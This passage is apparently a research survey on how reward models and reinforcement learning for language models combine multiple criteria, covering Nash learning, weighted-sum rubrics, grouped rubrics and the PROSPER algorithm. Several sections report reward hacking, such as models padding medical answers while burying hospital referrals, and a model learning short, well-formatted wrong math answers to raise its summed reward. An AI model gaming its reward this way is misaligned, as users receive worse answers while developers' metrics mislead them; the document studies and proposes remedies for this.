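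Munos and colleagues tested a practical version of Nash-MD on summaries of online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. In 59.8% of comparisons, the judge preferred the summary from one Nash-MD model to the summary from a model trained on a reward. They warn that this doesn't prove their method is superior, because the two methods relied on different learned models, which may have differed in quality. The comparison also can't test whether preferences are linear in mixtures, because the judge saw one summary from each model at a time.

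How much Nash learning differs from reward training depends on the preferences. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) consider a game in which the payoff for each pair of responses can be any measure of preference. They show that if the payoff is a score for one response plus a score for the other, the KL-penalised game has the same solution as reward training. The log-odds that one response is preferred to the other have this form if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the payoff is instead the probability of that preference, the two solutions are close only if the rewards are close together. Koriyama and Liang also object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it optimises the chatbot against the worst possible rival, even though the chatbot may never be compared with one.

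An average win rate hides how the wins are distributed. A response that beats half its rivals every time and the other half 20% of the time has the same average as one that beats each of them 60% of the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a risk measure that can give more weight to the bad cases. It reports better safety with no statistically significant fall in win rates.

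In their method, the value of a response is no longer linear in the rival's mixture, but a policy's own value, before the KL penalty, is still the weighted average of the values of its responses. The method therefore gives a policy no extra value for being a mixture that people like as a whole.

### Overall labels or one label per criterion

A developer who keeps to single responses must still decide what to ask about them. One option is to ask only for overall verdicts. A sufficiently flexible reward model can then learn any way of combining a response's qualities, including the reader's product of accuracy and readability, without anyone listing those qualities in advance.

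This loses the reason for each choice, as in the first section's example about the South African president. If most accurate answers in the data are also long, the reward model may learn to reward length. If the developer later wants accuracy to count for more, they have no separate accuracy score to adjust.

Overall verdicts also combine the judgments of people with different priorities. When their combined preferences form a cycle, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the developer collected. In the table above, response 1 loses to response 2 and beats response 3, so its reward falls if the data contain more comparisons with response 2. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model doesn't have this problem in principle, because it estimates each pair separately.

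The alternative is to ask people about each criterion separately, fit a reward to each set of answers, and then combine the rewards. The developer can then change how the rewards are combined without collecting new data, and can see which criterion explains a score. However, people have to answer more questions, and the combined reward leaves out any quality that isn't among the criteria.

A less obvious loss concerns the zero point of each score. As the first section explained, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose that answer X scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for readability, while Y scores 2 on both. Now add 5 to every readability score, which changes no prediction about which answer is more readable:

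| Way of combining the scores | X and Y with the original scores | X and Y with 5 added to readability |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 and 4 | 9 and 9 |
| Product | 3 and 4 | 18 and 14 |
| Lower of the two | 1 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

The sum treats the two answers alike in both versions, but the product and the lower score reverse their order. So a developer who learns criteria from comparisons alone can safely add the scores, given suitable weights, but can't use most other combinations without another way to fix the zero points. Ratings on a scale with fixed meanings would help, as would overall verdicts on some of the same answers. This limit matters for training on the worst criterion, the subject of the next section.

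With both kinds of label, one can estimate how people combine the criteria. But Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that the weights in a fitted weighted sum can misrepresent people's priorities. Suppose the reader who wants both qualities rates 10 answers that are accurate and readable, 30 that are only accurate, and 10 that are only readable. The reader values the first group at 1 and the rest at 0. The best-fitting weights, without a constant, are 0.14 for accuracy and 0.43 for readability. Readability appears to matter three times as much, although this reader treats the two alike. The weights differ only because the sample contains more answers that are only accurate than answers that are only readable.

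Kitch and Shah's method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall verdict. Because this assumption is weak, the method needs more data than a weighted sum does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N ratings on d criteria, so halving the bound takes eight times as many ratings with three criteria and 64 times as many with six. A weighted sum needs only about twice as many. Their algorithm therefore penalises departures from a weighted sum and uses held-out data to set the penalty's strength.

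### How well weighted sums fit human verdicts

The classic defence of simple weighted sums is Robyn Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. "Improper" models use weights other than the best-fitting ones, such as equal weights. In one of his examples, clinical psychologists used personality-test scores to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, while an equally weighted sum of the scores had a correlation of 0.34.

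Dawes argued that such sums work when each score points in a consistent direction and the measurements are noisy. This is good evidence that weighted sums predict facts well, but poor evidence that people's verdicts are weighted sums, because a weighted sum can closely approximate a different kind of rule. For example, if two ratings from 1 to 5 are independent and equally likely to take each value, a weighted sum explains 90% of the variation in their product. Its errors are worst for lopsided options. The product ranks (2, 3) above (5, 1), by 6 to 5, while a sum with equal weights ranks (5, 1) higher, also by 6 to 5.

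A good average fit is therefore less reassuring when a reward model is used for training than when it is used for prediction. Training reinforces the responses that score highest, and if those are lopsided, meaning strong on some criteria and weak on others, the model's errors will be concentrated in the responses being reinforced, where they do the most harm.

Whether people add up their criteria is a separate question from whether utility is linear within each criterion. A weighted sum can use curved utilities, so that, for example, a hotel's second star for service adds more than its fifth.

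Kitch and Shah tested the adding up itself, though with straight lines inside it. They took 332,349 hotel reviews that Tripadvisor users wrote in 2019. Each gave an overall rating from one to five stars and similar ratings for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. They fitted both models to 80% of the reviews and predicted the overall ratings in the rest:

| Mean squared error | Weighted sum | Flexible model |
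|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Part above the estimated noise | 0.041 | 0.013 |

The flexible model's total error was 11.6% lower than the weighted sum's. Both models were typically off by about half a star, mostly because people who give the same six ratings often disagree about the overall one. The weighted sum is therefore nearly as good at predicting the next review. But it is much worse at describing how the average reviewer combines the criteria, since the flexible model removes 69% of the error that doesn't come from this disagreement.

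The fitted curves for service, location and value also flatten out. When the other ratings are three stars, improving service helps most when it goes from one star to two, and raising any of the three from four stars to five adds almost nothing. But a weighted sum of curved utilities could produce the same pattern, so this pattern alone is not a reason to stop adding up the criteria.

Reviews of scientific papers provide stronger evidence. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews from the 2026 round of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers rate soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 0 to 10. They fitted models with different penalties for departing from a weighted sum. Predictions were best with no penalty and worst when the penalty forced an exact weighted sum. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the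 other criteria were at 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. No weighted sum can reproduce this, even with curved utilities, because it gives the same increase on one criterion the same value whatever the other scores are.

The weighted sum can still be defended, because reviewers might order papers by it but use the rating scale unevenly, with larger steps near the top. Extra points would then raise the rating more on strong papers, even though the sum alone decided which of two papers was better. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the order matters more than the spacing of the ratings. Refuting this defence would require reversals in the order, such as reviewers preferring scores of (1, 2) to (2, 1) but also (3, 2) to (2, 3). No weighted sum fits both choices unless the utilities inside it are curved.

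People's descriptions of their own reasoning are also evidence against simple sums. Kitch and Shah cite a 2025 interview study by Keswani and colleagues about who should get priority for a kidney transplant, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. A threshold on one criterion is again compatible with a sum, if the utility for each criterion can be curved, and 20 people are too few to show how common such rules are.

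A language model that supplies the labels may combine criteria differently from people. Kitch and Shah compared human reviews of ICLR papers from 2024 with reviews by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using about 27,000 reviews from each source. They estimated how each source turned scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating from 1 to 10. For the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's ratings typically differed from the human ones by about one point, and Llama's by more than two. A reward model trained on a language model's overall ratings would learn that model's way of combining criteria, even if people agreed with all its criterion scores.

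## Training language models on several criteria without fixed weights

Developers who ask about each criterion separately still have to combine the answers before they can train on them. Most use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for responses to a given prompt. A language model acts as judge and scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

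r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y)

where s(cₖ, x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x on criterion cₖ, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, have a language model choose the weights for each prompt. The weights then stay the same throughout training.

### Why developers add the scores up

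Models trained on weighted sums improve on most tests. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) mainly criticizes the practice but also reports such gains. Its experiments trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using rubrics for writing, dialogue, medicine and science. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model's average score rose from 39.2 to 45.6 and the larger one's from 44.0 to 50.4. In writing, two language models that judged the answers without seeing a rubric almost never preferred the untrained model.

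A sum also gives credit for partial success, so a response that meets 12 criteria scores higher than one that meets 11. These differences matter because the usual training algorithm in this field, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a reward that required a response to meet every criterion, this happened in about two thirds of the groups.

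Adding the scores also lets some of the judge's errors cancel. If the scores on ten criteria have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.03. As the previous section showed, shifting the zero point of any score doesn't change how the sum ranks responses.

### Making up points on easy criteria

A weighted sum rewards improvement on each criterion at a fixed rate, however hard the criterion is to meet. Suppose a medical rubric gives equal weight to sending a patient to hospital when necessary and to reminding them to drink water. The first takes clinical judgment, while almost any language model can do the second. A model that gets the hospital decision wrong can make up the lost points by reminding the patient to drink water.

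*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this effect from training on medical rubrics. It measured *coverage*, the score on rubrics like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that doctors wrote and training didn't use. For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

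The incentive existed before training began. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing could change it.

The proposed remedy divides the checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria are met. Suppose a group contains the hospital referral, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and two easy criteria, each of which it meets 90% of the time. If these events are independent, raising the probability of a correct referral by one percentage point raises the group's expected credit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 percentage points. The same increase on an easy criterion adds only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 points. In an equally weighted sum, either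 increase would add a third of a point. The full method also rewrites the groups and gives each a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

| Reward used to train the smaller model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
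| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| As above, but with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Adding up is therefore part of the problem, but even the best alternative recovers less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to the reward still adding up the groups. That is hard to reconcile with the last row, which has only one group, and so nothing to add, but no higher appropriateness. A more likely cause is that rubrics reward extra material even when the user didn't ask for it. The effect also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

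Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Their reward was the sum of scores for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. In five training steps the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the score for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, and its average accuracy on three sets of problems had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%.

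This need not be an accident of training, because equal weights can favour a short wrong answer on a hard problem. A correct answer in the right format and length earns 3, the highest possible reward. But hard problems need long solutions, and a solution that runs into the length limit loses points for format and length. Suppose it then earns nothing. A careful attempt that finishes 60% of the time, and is always right when it finishes, earns 1.8 on average, while a short wrong answer earns 2.

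But the weights are only part of the explanation. With the same equal weights, an older algorithm called proximal policy optimisation left accuracy at 54.3%, close to where it started. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, went from 8.5% to 15.9% under GRPO.

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in drug design, where models had to improve some properties of a molecule while keeping others stable. Training one model on the arithmetic mean of the property scores lowered its success rate from 33.7% to 24.2%, while training it on the geometric mean instead raised the rate to 39.7%. A single low score reduces the geometric mean more: scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3 and an arithmetic mean of 0.5. Converting all the properties to a common scale raised the rate further, to 48.9%. This conversion was added after the switch to the geometric mean, so the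 results don't show how well the arithmetic mean would have worked with scores on a common scale.

### The maximum-entropy Blackwell winner

Zhang and colleagues drop fixed weights altogether. They start from the Blackwell winner with the same threshold on every criterion, which is the policy whose lowest winning probability, over all criteria and all rivals, is as high as possible. To find it directly, one would have to train the strongest possible rival for each version of the policy. And a rival that was free to choose both the criterion and its own responses might make every policy look bad. So they penalise the rival for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before this training. The value of a policy π is

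V(π) = min_w min_π′ E_x[Σₖ wₖ(x) pₖ(π, π′ | x) + β KL(π′‖π₀)]

where pₖ(π, π′ | x) is the probability that π beats the rival π′ on criterion k for prompt x. The weights w(x) add up to one, and the rival chooses them separately for each prompt. A policy with the highest value is a *maximum-entropy Blackwell winner*. The KL penalty here restrains the rival, whereas in the previous section it restrained the policy in training.

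A policy can learn by playing against itself when there is only one criterion. With several, a policy that has to commit first is at a disadvantage, as the example of two totally opposed options showed. Playing against itself wouldn't reveal this weakness, because every policy scores 0.50 against itself on every criterion. The policy has to prepare for a rival that responds to it, which would normally mean training the rival too. PROSPER, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses three steps to avoid training a rival.

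**A formula for the rival.** For a given policy and given weights, the strongest rival is

π′(y′) ∝ π₀(y′) exp(−p(π, y′)/β)

where p(π, y′) is the weighted probability that the policy beats response y′. The rival takes the reference policy and shifts probability towards the responses that the policy tends to lose to. Substituting this formula into the value leaves

−β ln E[exp(−p(π, y′)/β)]

with the average taken over responses from the reference policy. One can estimate this by sampling from π₀, without training a second model.

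Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. On accuracy, the policy in training beats one of them with probability 0.80 and the other with probability 0.30. On readability it ties with both. The results depend on β:

| β | Rival's weight on the stronger response (accuracy) | Value on accuracy | Value on readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
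| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Close to zero | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The value is concave in the weights, so a mixture of criteria never gives a lower value than the worst single criterion. The rival therefore puts all the weight on that criterion. For each prompt, PROSPER calculates the value for each criterion and keeps the lowest. In the example, the worst criterion is readability when β is 1 and accuracy when β is 0.1, so the choice of β can affect which criterion the model learns to improve.

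**A regression.** Each sampled response z gets a number g(z), the rate at which it beats the rival's responses on the worst criterion. PROSPER then fits the new policy so that, for pairs of responses z and z′,

(1/η)[ln(π_new(z)/π_old(z)) − ln(π_new(z′)/π_old(z′))] ≈ g(z) − g(z′)

where η is the step size. If z wins 70% of the time, z′ wins 40%, and η is 1, the probability of z relative to z′ should grow by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35. Repeating this least-squares fit gradually raises the policy's value. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and kept only the pairs with the largest gaps.

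They prove that at least one of the first T policies comes within a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε) of the best value, where ε is the regression error and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. This ratio can be enormous for long texts, so the regression may have to be almost exact. The proof also assumes a starting policy that gives every response the same probability, but PROSPER starts from the reference policy.

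### How often judges go in circles, and how well PROSPER does

Zhang and colleagues also separate the criteria because language models used as judges often have cyclic preferences. They had their judge, Qwen3-14B, compare responses to 100 prompts, either on the whole checklist at once or on one item at a time. With enough responses per prompt, cycles were frequent under both methods, and often no response beat all the others. Judging items separately made both problems rarer but didn't eliminate them.

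Some of these cycles may be noise. A judge who chose at random in every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three responses, and ten responses contain 120 such sets. Separate items may also look more consistent partly because two responses that both satisfy an item can tie on it.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues. They compared PROSPER with a weighted sum, for which they used the same kind of regression, and with two simplified versions of PROSPER. One version asked the judge for a single verdict on the whole checklist, and the other replaced the adaptive rival with the reference policy. GPT-5 mini judged the answers on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval:

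| Training | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval adjusted for length, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| Weighted sum | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 26.2 |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 34.8 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 35.8 |

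PROSPER ranks first in every column but one. But for the larger model on AlpacaEval, the version with a single verdict did just as well, so separate criteria can't explain the gain there. Separate criteria seem to matter more on Arena-Hard and for the smaller model, though the published scores have no error bars.

PROSPER also differs from the weighted sum in several ways at once, including that it relied on comparisons between two responses rather than scores for single responses. The model that Viswanathan and colleagues released scored 28.1 on the length-adjusted benchmark, while Zhang and colleagues' version scored only 17.2, so some of PROSPER's lead there may come from how Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the method. With PROSPER, the larger model's average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7.

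In direct comparisons, PROSPER's responses also beat the untrained model's about three quarters of the time, but the judge was the same model that guided the training. Language models made all these judgments, so the results are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

### Combining criteria before or after averaging

PROSPER averages over draws from the two policies on each criterion before it picks the worst criterion, so it can rank a mixture above all its components. In the example of the two opposed options, without the KL penalty, each option alone has a value of 0 and an even mixture has a value of 0.25.

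The grouped rubrics and the geometric mean instead combine the criteria for each response first, and training then maximises the average result. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) does this too, using a graph of which criteria depend on which. As with any other reward, some single response is then always best.

Projection methods first average the policy's scores on each criterion, then use the gaps between those averages and the target as weights for the next round of training, following Blackwell's method for repeated games. If the target is at least 0.6 on both accuracy and readability, and the policy averages 0.5 and 0.3, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3. Readability then gets three quarters of the weight until the averages change. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies this method to language models, and *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions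 to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) lists that work among the uses of Blackwell's theorem. An earlier method, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), similarly trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group of people is worst off.

Yuan and colleagues also combine the scores of single responses, but with weights that depend on the policy's recent averages. A criterion gains weight if its average score is lower than the others', varies a lot, or has stopped improving. In mathematics this raised average accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 45.9% for fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as format or length. But the scores for format and length fell, so the average across all three criteria was 66.8, lower than the 75.4 reached with equal fixed weights. Most people would accept lower format and length scores in exchange for higher accuracy, and equal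 weights don't reflect that priority.

| Method | What it combines | Can a mixture beat every single response? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scores of one response | No |
| Grouped rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Verdicts on one response | No |
| Geometric mean of Gao and colleagues | Scores of one molecule | No |
| Changing weights of Yuan and colleagues | Scores of one response, with weights based on the policy's averages | Not while the weights stay the same |
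| Projection towards a target set | The policy's average scores | Yes |
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | The average reward for each group of people | Yes |
| PROSPER | The policy's average win rates | Yes |

For a chatbot, averaging each criterion over responses before taking the worst one can reward the wrong behaviour. Take the two bad answers from the section on axioms, one accurate but unreadable and the other readable but wrong. A chatbot that gives each of them half the time averages ½ on both criteria, so it scores ½, while one that always gives the same bad answer scores 0. If we instead take the worst criterion of each response first, both chatbots score 0, which is right because every user gets a useless answer.

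The earlier defence of averaging first, that one person uses the policy many times, hardly applies to PROSPER, which averages over responses to a single prompt. The defence would cover only a user who asks for several drafts. Averaging first is more reasonable when the criteria represent groups of people, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*, because a policy can then serve one group with some responses and another group with others.

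### Noise, scales and thresholds

A rule that trains on whichever criterion scores worst is sensitive to noise. Suppose ten criteria all have a true score of 0.50, and the judge's estimates have a standard error of 0.05 on nine of them and 0.20 on the tenth. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the tenth criterion will look worst about 36% of the time, so more than a third of the training effort would go toward what may be mostly measurement error. The average of the ten scores is less noisy, with a standard error of only 0.025.

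PROSPER is vulnerable to this problem because it samples two responses per policy and so estimates each win rate from only four comparisons, although it queries the judge five times per comparison. Requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group creates a similar weakness. If the judge wrongly rejects each satisfied criterion 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all six criteria in a group gets credit only 74% of the time.

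The method of Yuan and colleagues gives extra weight to criteria whose scores vary more. With their default settings, and all else equal, a criterion with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The extra weight helped in mathematics, where removing it lowered accuracy on the hardest problems from 32.0% to 20.6%, but a program checked those answers. When the scores come from an unreliable judge, the same rule could direct training towards the judge's mistakes.

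The criteria also need comparable scales. A common way to score a criterion is to ask the judge whether the response meets it and take the log-odds of "yes". Suppose responses that meet one criterion score 20 points higher on it than those that don't, but for another criterion the gap is only 5 points. In an unweighted sum, the first criterion counts four times as much as the second.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests dividing each score by its gap as a solution, using correct labels to measure the gaps. The share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that division makes noise relatively larger where the gap is small. If both criteria have noise of 3 points, it becomes 0.15 on the first and 0.60 on the second.

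The paper's own method clips the scores by finding a typical low and high score for each prompt and moving anything outside this range to the nearer end. It then adds the scores as usual. This raised the share to 77.2%. Keeping the plain sum but replacing the judge, Mistral-7B, with a larger model raised it to 84.9%, so improving the judge helped more than clipping the scores. Clipping made a bigger difference in training, where the model scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for the unclipped sum and 43.3 without training.

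Fan and colleagues also found that the dataset's official importance weights often failed to improve the rankings. This is weak evidence against such weights, because the "correct" ranking is based on how many criteria each response meets, so all criteria count equally.

Another way to deal with noise is to treat the verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality, much as an examiner infers ability from answers to easy and hard questions. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports scores 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science. In the standard form of the model, the verdicts still enter as a weighted sum, with more weight on criteria that sharply separate good responses from bad ones. The approach assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, so it suits several checks on whether an explanation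 is correct better than it suits comfort and speed, where doing well on one may mean doing badly on the other.

The alternatives to fixed weights also require someone to decide which failures cannot be offset by strengths elsewhere. Gao and colleagues give each property of a molecule a target, and a property that just reaches its target scores 0.5. Pharmacology offers some guidance on setting such targets, but there is no comparable guidance on how readable an answer must be. In the grouped rubrics, a language model makes these decisions for every prompt when it groups the criteria and writes the failure clauses. PROSPER avoids separate thresholds by using equal ones, which also involves a value judgment.

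Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that when goals are uncertain or have several dimensions, training a model towards one fixed weighting makes it less useful for other purposes. He favours applying preferences after training when goals may change, provided users can do this well. The same concern applies to target sets and worst-criterion rules, because training builds them into the policy too. A developer who keeps the separate scores can change the rule later, but may have to retrain the model.
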